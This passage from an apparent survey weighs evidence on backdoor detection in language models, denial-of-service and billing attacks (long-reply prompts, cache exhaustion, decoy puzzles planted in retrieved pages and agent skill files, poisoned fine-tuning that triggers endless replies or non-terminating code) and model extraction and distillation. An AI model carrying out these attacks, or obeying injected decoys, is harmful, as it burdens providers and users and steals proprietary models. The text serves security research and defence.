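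In nearly all these studies, the researchers either planted the backdoor themselves or downloaded a model with a published trigger. Knowing the trigger can influence the features they select, the thresholds they set and the behaviours they test for. A real attacker would choose a backdoor with the published detectors in mind, and cryptographic proofs show that some backdoors could escape any efficient search.

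The test models are also small and open, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and most of the backdoors came from fine-tuning on data with a large share of poisoned examples. Kumar poisoned 40% of the examples because lower shares hadn't worked in such a small model. If a backdoor entered a much larger model through a few web pages, and the model then had months of further training, the backdoor might leave fainter or different traces.

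Qin, Hua and colleagues provide some direct evidence that success on simple backdoors doesn't carry over to more realistic settings. They tried to reconstruct triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the planted action, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its own trigger. The tester needs permission to train the model and still has to check whether the stated trigger is right.

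Openly released models with planted triggers partly remedy this by letting one team test its detector on another team's backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues included two such models, and Haselhorst and colleagues included four. Gaperon, an open family of French and English models, is especially useful because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, a stage that most detection studies leave out. But once a trigger is public, researchers can tune their detectors to it, intentionally or not. A stricter test would keep the triggers secret until each team had submitted its results and include enough clean models to measure false alarms.

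## Experiments that exhaust the capacity to serve a model

A denial-of-service attack on a language model doesn't need a hidden trigger. Some requests use far more computing time and memory than others, and anyone with an ordinary account can look for them. Researchers have found many ways to make a model produce very long answers, but they have much less evidence that those answers slow down a commercial service for other people.

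### What an answer costs

A model reads the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill stage, but needs another pass for each token of its reply. The computation for a reply therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length, according to *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

A long reply also takes up memory. For every token in the prompt and the reply, each layer of the network produces numbers called keys and values, which the model needs again for every later token. The server stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the formula for its size:

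cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the server storing both a key and a value. A head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer, and its dimension is the length of the list of numbers it produces. A model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and store each number in 2 bytes. Each token then needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, so a request with 8,192 tokens of context needs 1 GiB.

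Suppose this model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory, 90% of which the server may use. The weights take up about 16 GB and leave about 27 GB for the cache, enough for about 25 requests of 8,192 tokens at once. Each request's cache grows until the reply ends, so a few very long replies can crowd out many short ones.

A simple queue shows why a small number of costly requests matters. Suppose a server can handle 10 ordinary requests a second and receives 8, so it keeps up easily. Then 5% of the requests start to cost 20 times as much as the rest. The average cost, measured in ordinary requests, becomes

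0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

The server can now handle only about 5.1 requests a second (10 / 1.95). It still receives 8, so the queue grows by almost 3 every second. After an hour, more than 10,000 requests are waiting.

The attacker needs fewer than 5% of requests to be resource-intensive. The server falls behind at about 1.3%, which is just over six a minute. That is below the ten requests a minute that Li and colleagues give as a typical limit for one account.

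Real servers, however, process many requests together in a batch rather than one at a time. This changes who has to wait, so the example shows only the mechanism.

### Prompts that produce long answers

Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples" in 2020, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. They work because inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the team increased energy use and delay about thirtyfold on language models whose internals they could read. They also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds with a single input.

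Li and colleagues say that some of the tricks used against the language models of 2020, such as deliberate misspellings, have lost most of their effect because current models split text into tokens in a way that handles typing errors better. Later attacks mostly try to make the reply longer.

ThinkTrap does this with black-box access alone. A search program sends a 20-token prompt, measures the length of the reply, and uses it to choose new prompts that might produce longer replies. Li and colleagues ran it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens. The search found a prompt that reached the cutoff with a budget of 10,000 tokens on four of the models and at most 100,000 on the others. The searches whose prices they list cost between 2 and 44 cents.

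Prompts that worked on one 8-billion-parameter model didn't transfer well, mostly producing fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models and even on other models from the same Llama family. They worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data, so the weakness probably comes from fine-tuning rather than the architecture.

A reply of 4,096 tokens is also not very long by current standards, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), these models used an average of 4,276 reasoning tokens on ordinary questions from a benchmark called SimpleBench and about 12,300 on problems from a school mathematics competition. With the attack prompts, the average was about 19,300 across seven open and three commercial models. An honest customer with hard problems can therefore cost a provider almost two-thirds as much as an attacker, which makes it difficult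 to identify an attack by length alone.

### Whether other users have to wait

A long reply is a denial of service only if it makes the service worse for someone else. ThinkTrap reports that its attack can cut throughput to 1% of normal, but Li and colleagues measured slowdowns only on private servers. On commercial services, they measured only the length of replies. The abstract mentions commercial services before it gives the throughput figure, so readers could easily think the figure comes from those services.

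One of these servers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are older consumer GPUs. The researchers sent 10 attack prompts a minute and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. When they repeated the test with shorter reply limits, the server still slowed down at 256 tokens and stayed stable only at 128.

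Li and colleagues take this as evidence that limits on length are a poor defence, but it is at least as much evidence of a weak server. Ten replies of 256 tokens a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, and a server that can't keep up with that would also struggle with ordinary customers. The test shows how a small, badly matched installation fails, which is useful to someone who runs one, but it is little guide to how a large provider would cope.

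Wang and colleagues found that on a well-designed server, long replies hardly delay other users. They used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, to run an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one 48 GB GPU. vLLM uses continuous batching, so a waiting request starts as soon as any request in the batch finishes, and a short request doesn't have to wait for a long one to end. Even when 50–75% of the requests were attacks, normal users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their reply, and each later token took about 7% longer.

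They also calculate that, in a batch with B places, one attack request delays a normal user's first token on average by at most the attack's prefill time divided by B. With 16 places and a prefill time of 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the reply becomes. This holds only while the server has spare capacity and enough memory.

The paper's own attack, "Fill and Squeeze", aims to use up the server's cache memory. Once the cache is full, vLLM's default settings don't admit the next request in the queue until there is room for it. All the requests behind it wait too, even those small enough to fit. If the requests already running need more memory than is available, the server interrupts one of them, deletes its cache and recomputes it later. The attack fills the cache with long replies, then uses shorter ones to keep the server at this limit.

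The table shows the average wait for the first token, in seconds, for normal users of three models. ExtendAttack is an earlier method of producing long replies. The researchers ran it on a fixed schedule, regardless of the server's state.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary-looking prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
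| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

At the token prices that Wang and colleagues assumed, each Fill and Squeeze run cost less than a dollar. Their table also weakens their claim that the older attacks are "largely ineffective". On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone delayed other users more than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary-looking prompts. The server had to interrupt requests hundreds of times during the ExtendAttack run, a sign that memory had run out. Long replies can evidently delay other users without careful timing if they fill the cache.

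These results come from the default settings on a single GPU. When the researchers spread the model over four GPUs instead of two without strengthening the attack, the delays fell sharply, and eight GPUs neutralised the attack. A large provider has far more than eight, so an attacker would need many more requests. The attack would be easier during busy periods, because normal traffic already fills part of the cache. In a test based on real traffic records, it cost about 40% less during those periods.

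### Attacks on the bill

An attacker who pays by the token also pays for the long replies she provokes. She might accept the expense to slow a rival's service, and *Chatter Attack* (2026) names business competitors among the likely attackers. Other attacks make somebody else pay. The service may then run at normal speed while its owner's costs rise, so the loss is only financial unless the owner runs out of money or hits a spending limit.

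*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) attacks applications that let a reasoning model read web pages, documents or code. The attacker puts a decoy puzzle on a page that the application is likely to retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model works through the puzzle before answering. The user gets a normal answer, and the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning, which providers often hide.

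The researchers tested nine models on five kinds of question. The much-quoted figure of 46 times as many reasoning tokens comes from OpenAI's o1:

| Task for o1 | Normal reasoning tokens | With the decoy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about short Wikipedia passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| General factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| Tracking where objects are in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
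| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The decoy added roughly the same number of tokens each time, between 6,400 and 7,300. The ratio varies mainly because some of the original questions needed very little reasoning, so the number of added tokens is a better measure of the extra computation. Ratios can mislead in other ways too. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, points out that one reported ratio of 286.7 compares the length of the output with that of the attacker's prompt instead of a normal reply.

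For GPT-5, the decoy added about 3,000 tokens to each factual question, or about 3 cents at the price Kumar and colleagues quote, $10 per million tokens. An application that answered a million such questions would lose about $30,000, while one that retrieved the page a few times a day would lose very little. The damage therefore depends on how often users' questions lead to the poisoned page.

Coding agents were vulnerable too. When a skill file (a file of instructions that the agent loads for a task) contained a decoy, OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 used 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, Codex 4.3 times as many and Claude Code 2.8 times as many. All three still passed every test of the finished software, so their users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

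The researchers also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. On factual questions with the decoy, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. But the OpenAI result reversed on the Wikipedia passages, where GPT-5 used 2,940 tokens and o3-mini used 4,900.

None of the three prompt-injection detectors they tried flagged the decoys. This is unsurprising, since a puzzle contains nothing forbidden.

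Agents that use outside tools create another way to run up a bill. In each step, the agent calls a tool, adds the result to its context and sends the whole context back to the model. The owner pays for the old results again at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total number of input tokens after N calls to the model as

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

where P is the length of the starting prompt and T is the length of each tool result. With P at 1,000 and T at 2,000, a task that takes 20 calls uses 400,000 input tokens. One that takes 40 calls uses 1.6 million, four times as many. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning long results and encouraging the agent to keep calling.

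Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times as large as the input to the first call. This ratio also needs careful interpretation, because total input grows in harmless sessions too. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless one, which cost $0.025. Both sums are small, but an agent may run thousands of sessions a day.

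### Poisoned models that don't stop

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make long replies easier to produce. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues first asked seven models directly for extremely long output, such as the same word repeated thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, and their replies averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes a reply longer than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data.

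The experiment used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and ten training examples, nine of them normal. The tenth paired a request for repetition with an answer as long as the model could produce. Before the poisoning, GPT-4o's replies to 100 similar requests averaged 489 tokens. Afterwards, every reply ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. GPT-4o mini gave the same result, and the training cost less than a dollar. Scores for ordinary answers barely changed.

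The attacker has to poison one example in ten, which is a large share of the data, and persuade other people to use the resulting model. The experiment is also from 2024, and *ReasoningBomb* showed that current reasoning models can exceed 16,384 tokens without any poisoning, so an attacker now gains less from this method.

Gao and colleagues also planted backdoors in four open models by poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data, so that a short phrase in the prompt triggered a long reply. When the attacker could change only the data, triggered replies averaged between about 3,000 and 9,700 tokens. When the attacker could also change the training method to penalise the model for producing the token that ends a reply, the averages rose to between 13,700 and 16,400. Replies without the trigger stayed at around 80 to 165 tokens, so a black-box tester who never used the trigger would have seen nothing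 odd, even if they recorded the length of every reply.

A limit on reply length would contain these attacks, but not another in the same study, in which the researchers trained coding agents to respond to the trigger by writing a program that never finishes. The attack worked on every triggered task. The program takes only a few tokens to write, and the damage comes from running it, so the obvious defence is a timeout.

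Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, had earlier trained models to use more energy and respond more slowly on every input, with no trigger. An owner could notice this more easily than a triggered attack, provided she had a clean model to compare.

### What one account can measure

A tester with an ordinary account can measure tokens, delays and charges, but can't see how much spare capacity the provider has or how it schedules requests. If replies slow down, the cause could be the test, other customers' traffic or a change in the hardware.

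Tokens arrive more slowly as the server's cache fills, because the GPU has to read the cache of every active request to produce the next token. Wang and colleagues trained a small program to estimate cache use from these delays, and its estimates followed the true values closely. But they trained it on true values from a server matching the one they attacked, and an outsider rarely knows what hardware and software a commercial provider uses. A provider can also hide these delays by sending the reply in larger pieces.

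The published experiments therefore leave a gap between what researchers measured on commercial models and what they measured on shared servers.

| Study | Measured on commercial models | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reply length up to 4,096 tokens | Private servers only |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | One private server with up to eight GPUs |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning tokens and accuracy | Not measured |
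| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens and list prices | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Reply length up to 16,384 tokens | Not measured |

Closing the gap from outside would require trying to overload a live service, which providers' terms commonly forbid. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a limited number of queries, within the published rules, and reported their method to the providers in October 2025. They ran the stress tests on their university's machines with the administrators' permission. Wang and colleagues also avoided public services. This restraint is right, but it leaves the strongest claims about commercial providers untested in public. A full answer requires a load test on a private copy of the system.

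### Limits and their costs

Providers and application owners can limit the number of requests, the length of replies, each customer's share of the server, and the money spent on each task. These limits all affect legitimate users too.

| Limit | How an attacker might get round it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Send a few very costly requests, or use several accounts | Delays for agents and programs that send requests in bursts |
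| Length of each reply | Send more requests, or make an agent repeat its calls | Long proofs, programs and reports break off early |
| Tokens per turn on the server | Send long requests from many accounts at once | Long replies take more time |
| Cache memory per customer | Use identities that the provider can't connect | Less room for long documents |
| Money per task or per month | Use up the allowance, so that the service stops | Long tasks end before they are finished |

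Ten requests a minute produce 5,000 tokens a minute if each reply is 500 tokens long, but almost 330,000 if each is 32,768 tokens long. This supports OWASP's advice not to rely on counting requests. Limits per account also fail if the attacker has many accounts, either opened under different names or stolen from paying customers.

Limiting output length is simple, but the 128-token limit that protected ThinkTrap's small server would make a chatbot useless for most purposes. In reasoning models, hidden reasoning can also use up the whole allowance. Kumar and colleagues warn that the user may then pay for an incomplete or even empty reply.

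Fairer scheduling did better in Li and colleagues' tests. They let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before it went to the back of the queue. This protected a server with eight processors from a single attacker, but long replies took more time. They expect it to work less well when many attackers send long requests at once. A filter for repetitive text stopped only a few tens of attack prompts before the server failed, because the replies rambled without repeating themselves exactly.

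Spending limits protect the owner's money but reduce availability. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. When they let the agent spend more as long as it was making progress, it completed 22. The test covered only 24 tasks and one model, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the difference is large. The flexible limit also requires a reliable way to recognise progress, which an attacker who controls a tool has a strong incentive to fake.

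Few developers seem to have built in such protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools and found visible safeguards of this kind in 71. Some owners may have set limits that a code scan wouldn't find, such as in their provider's billing settings.

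## Copying a model through its public interface

Someone with an ordinary account can also try to copy the model. They might recover some of its exact parameters, learn facts about its architecture, such as the width of its layers, or train another model to imitate its behaviour. All three count as model extraction, but they give the attacker very different things. The best-known attack on exact parameters recovered only the last layer. Architectural facts are easy to get but of limited use. A competitor would mostly want the behaviour, and can copy it without knowing any of the parameters.

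### The last layer as a tall matrix

Before a language model picks its next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer turns this vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer is a matrix W with one row per token and d columns:

scores = W × hidden vector

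The vocabulary is much larger than d, so W is tall and narrow. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and d is 4,096. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this shape to recover W from a model's answers.

A toy model with four tokens and d = 2 shows how. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, hidden vector (4, 3) |
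|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every list of four numbers from this model is a mixture of the two columns of W, so two lists that aren't multiples of each other are enough to build all the rest. Here the third list is the sum of the first two. However many more prompts the attacker tries, each new list is also a mixture of the first two, so d must be 2.

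The attacker can now use the first two lists as the columns of a substitute matrix, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives 4, 3, 7 and 5, the correct scores for prompt 3. The real model gets the same scores from a different matrix and a different vector, (4, 3). The two matrices are related by

substitute = W × G

where G is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. In other words, the attacker has recovered the last layer up to an invertible change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for a standard transformer, queries can't recover W exactly, because the earlier layers could compensate for some changes of coordinates without altering any answer.

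Real scores contain rounding errors, so a new list never fits the old ones perfectly. The attacker instead computes singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the lists, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, where d is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, it came at 757, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

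### What the attack took from OpenAI

Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model using certain words. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. In each query, they boosted four tokens so that these appeared in the top five beside a fixed reference token, then subtracted the boost to recover the four tokens' scores.

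With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

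OpenAI confirmed that all five values of d were right. Finding d took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each of the GPT-3.5 models. Recovering the layer takes more queries because the attacker needs scores for every token in the vocabulary, while finding d requires scores for only slightly more than d tokens. The researchers recovered the layer only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. After the best change of coordinates, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.0007.

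The rest of each model stayed secret. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, less than 2% of the total. The layers below it apply non-linear functions, and even one of these invalidates the argument about mixtures, so Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer down. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had taken.

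The team reported the weakness in December 2023. According to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and OpenAI responded by limiting queries that use both a logit bias and log-probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. An attacker who can't see probabilities can still adjust the bias until a token becomes the model's top choice, and the amount of bias needed reveals that token's score. The most efficient version of this took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as before. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

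### Architectural facts and signatures

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose a power of two for d, Finlayson's team guessed 4,096 and suspected that faulty outputs had inflated the reading. From that guess, they estimated that the model probably had around 7 billion parameters, like other models of that width, unless it used only part of its weights for each token. OpenAI confirmed the true value of d to Carlini's team but asked them not to publish it.

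Finlayson and colleagues focused more on auditing than on theft. The set of score lists that a model can produce works as a signature, because two models with different last layers almost never share it. In tests on Pythia, the signature differed even between versions saved at different points in one training run. A customer could use it to check whether the provider had changed the model without saying so. If the scores for a prompt change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the other layers. If both change, the last layer has changed.

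This would be valuable to a black-box tester, who otherwise has little evidence of which model is answering, but it needs the same features that providers restricted to prevent theft. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the harm, since knowing d doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

Interfaces that return log-probabilities still leak smaller details about a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single call to work out the number format in which a commercial model computes its scores. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A competitor could learn something from this about how OpenAI saves computing time, but far too little to copy the model.

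### Training an imitation

To copy behaviour, an attacker uses distillation. The model being copied is the teacher and the imitation is the student. The usual procedure, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out formally, is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers:

1. The attacker collects prompts that cover the skill to be copied.
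2. The attacker sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. Training software fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which makes the teacher's tokens more likely.

For one answer with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the software tries to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(rₜ | prompt, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.1.

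This procedure doesn't require the teacher's scores. Distillation works better with them, because they also show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that a student of a closed model must learn from text alone. An attacker can also save money by copying one valuable skill, such as mathematics or coding, instead of general ability. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes this as the more relevant threat and cites Anthropic's report of campaigns that targeted a few such skills.

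### How much ability passes to the copy

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six extraction methods under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. They varied the number of queries for four of the methods. Of these, SeqKD is the plain procedure above. SODA adds preference training, in which the student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Model Leeching strips each reply down to the answer itself, and QEDKS generates its own follow-up questions. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six standard tests.

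| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 made almost no difference, or made the student worse. This doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to steal a model. The student was already a capable assistant before the attack, so most of the 61% may have been there from the start. Liu and colleagues don't report the student's initial score or the teacher's score. They also kept the main training settings fixed as the data grew. The SeqKD student repeated itself about four times as much with 10,000 queries as with 100, which suggests that the training went wrong, rather than that the student had already learned all it could from the teacher.

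Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the student's answers resembled the teacher's on 3,000 new prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 queries, SeqKD and Model Leeching produced equally accurate students, but the SeqKD student scored 0.337 for resemblance and the Model Leeching student only 0.073. A student can therefore become good at the same tasks without answering like its teacher, which matters to an investigator looking for a copy, though perhaps not to a thief who wants the teacher's skills.

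*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes the control missing here. A small student model queried a closed teacher model while attempting long tasks, then was trained on the results. It scored 59.8 on the test set, compared with 52.1 for a version trained on its own unaided successes, so the teacher's advice added 7.7 points beyond what the student could gain from practice. A version trained to imitate the teacher's responses scored 55.4, which suggests that an attacker with a better training method than plain imitation could get more out of the same teacher.

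The copy tends to do worse than the original on unfamiliar problems. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a teacher model solved 20 of 44 tasks that were unlike the training examples. Its 8-billion-parameter student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half as many. The comparison is small, but half is a lot for a student that seems to have been trained on only 37 of the teacher's solutions.

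A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped on most tasks, but on some, including a test of formal fallacies, at least one student scored lower after distillation than before.

These controlled studies rarely use more than about 10,000 prompts, and most of the student models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They therefore provide little evidence of what a large company could gain with millions of queries and a much larger student.

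### Hiding the scores and the reasoning

Hiding log-probabilities, as OWASP advises, protects the last layer and the number format. It does much less against distillation, because a student model can learn from the text output.

Several providers of reasoning models show only a summary of the model's reasoning, because the full text would teach a student model how to reach the answer as well as what it is. Some evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning helps. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that removing it cut a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its coding.

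An attacker can try to reconstruct the reasoning that a service hides. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from the summaries and answers that a service shows. They applied it to about 10,000 inputs answered by GPT-5.4 mini. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 16.4% on a mathematics test after training on the summaries and answers alone, and 52.4% after training on the reconstructed reasoning.

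Some of that gain may have come from DeepSeek-R1 rather than GPT-5.4 mini, because the reconstructing model had learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoner. Another comparison reduces this problem by using a much weaker model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for the reconstruction. A Qwen student scored 19.7% on a science and mathematics exam after training on the weak model's own reasoning, and 31.6% after training on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output. The 11.9-point difference is better evidence that the student gained something from GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning, or at least from its answers.

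In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also found that student models gained some ability from the reasoning summaries of commercial models, without reconstructing the full reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Answers that teach badly

Another kind of defence alters the answers so that they remain useful to customers but make poor training material. Antidistillation sampling, the most studied example, favours tokens that would harm a small stand-in student model if it trained on them. In the original test, a setting that lowered the teacher model's accuracy by 20%, a loss customers would notice, lowered the student's by about 40%.

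In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but a slightly more determined attacker. The altered answers often contained long repetitions. Deleting these before training required no extra queries and recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. The attacker could also ask again whenever the teacher got a problem wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at the three mildest of the five settings tested.

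Some services, including DeepSeek, let users supply the beginning of the model's reply. Using this feature to start every reply with the same word raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. Anthropic dropped the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

An attacker can improve the copy without making extra queries. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a student model that gave more weight to the most useful answers scored roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than one that weighted all answers equally. The effect of antidistillation sampling, a defense against copying, depends on the extraction method. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered the accuracy of a QEDKS student by 3.5 points and a SeqKD student by 0.8, but raised that of a SODA student by 0.6.

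### Spotting the traffic

A provider can also check its customers' queries for signs of extraction. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries, with 20 batches from each attack.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

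Two of the detectors caught QEDKS every time, because it builds nearly all its queries from templates and follow-ups, which look unlike normal use. SeqKD took its queries from a fixed pool, and 80% of that pool was prompts that real users had typed to chatbots, so almost nothing distinguished its queries from normal use.

The false-alarm figures come from only four ordinary batches, so even a detector that raised no false alarms could have a true rate as high as about 53% (the 95% upper limit). A provider with millions of customers would need a far larger test before suspending anyone's account.

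Some detectors look for accounts whose queries differ from a typical customer's. They work less well against an attacker with many accounts, unless the provider can link the accounts, perhaps through payment details or network addresses.

### Marking the answers

A provider that can't stop the copying may still want to prove that it happened. A watermark slightly changes the model's word choices in a pattern that only the provider knows. A student model trained on watermarked answers might learn the pattern, and a statistical test could then detect it in the student's own text.

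Liu and colleagues tried three such schemes with 1,000 queries each, and none worked reliably. The results were especially awkward for one of them, Radioactivity. Its test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance, so a low value points to copying.

| Student | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
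| QEDKS | 0.0000000261 | 0.0000000254 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would flag the SODA student trained without a watermark and miss the one trained with it. For QEDKS, it gave very strong positive results for both students, so it was evidently responding to something other than the watermark. A court shown only the last figure in the table would therefore be badly misled. A thousand answers may be too few to leave a clear trace, and the schemes might work better with more.

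Liu and colleagues also had an attacker paraphrase the watermarked answers, or translate them into French and back, before training the student on them. Both methods weakened the Radioactivity signal, which had not been convincing to begin with. Both also made the student resemble the teacher much less, and translation cut the student's accuracy by more than 9 points.

Fingerprinting compares the finished models without changing the teacher's answers. DuFFin, the method in the benchmark, asked each suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often its answers agreed with the teacher's. It should have ranked three extracted students above four models that were not copies, but in 10 of the 12 pairings of a copy with a non-copy, the non-copy agreed with the teacher more often. The model with the highest agreement was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an official, smaller model from the teacher's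 family. Seven models are too few to reject the method in general, but the case shows that ordinary similarity between related models can easily be mistaken for theft.

### What a tester learns from trying

A tester who extracts something has proved a weakness. Carlini and colleagues recovered the correct hidden dimension, d, of five OpenAI models, and that alone showed that the interface leaked. A distillation test is harder to interpret because a student model may perform well without having learned much from the teacher. The tester should therefore measure the student before training and also train a second student without the teacher's help, for example on its own successful attempts. The tester should count as extraction only the improvement that the first student shows over both of these baselines.

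A failed attempt to copy a model is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a tester with a $500 budget fails, a company willing to spend $5 million might still succeed, perhaps with a larger student model or an unpublished training method. Libon and colleagues propose describing an attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the features of the interface. Their experiments show why a test report should include all three. The same defence looked strong against an attacker who asked each question once but weak against one who could ask it four times.

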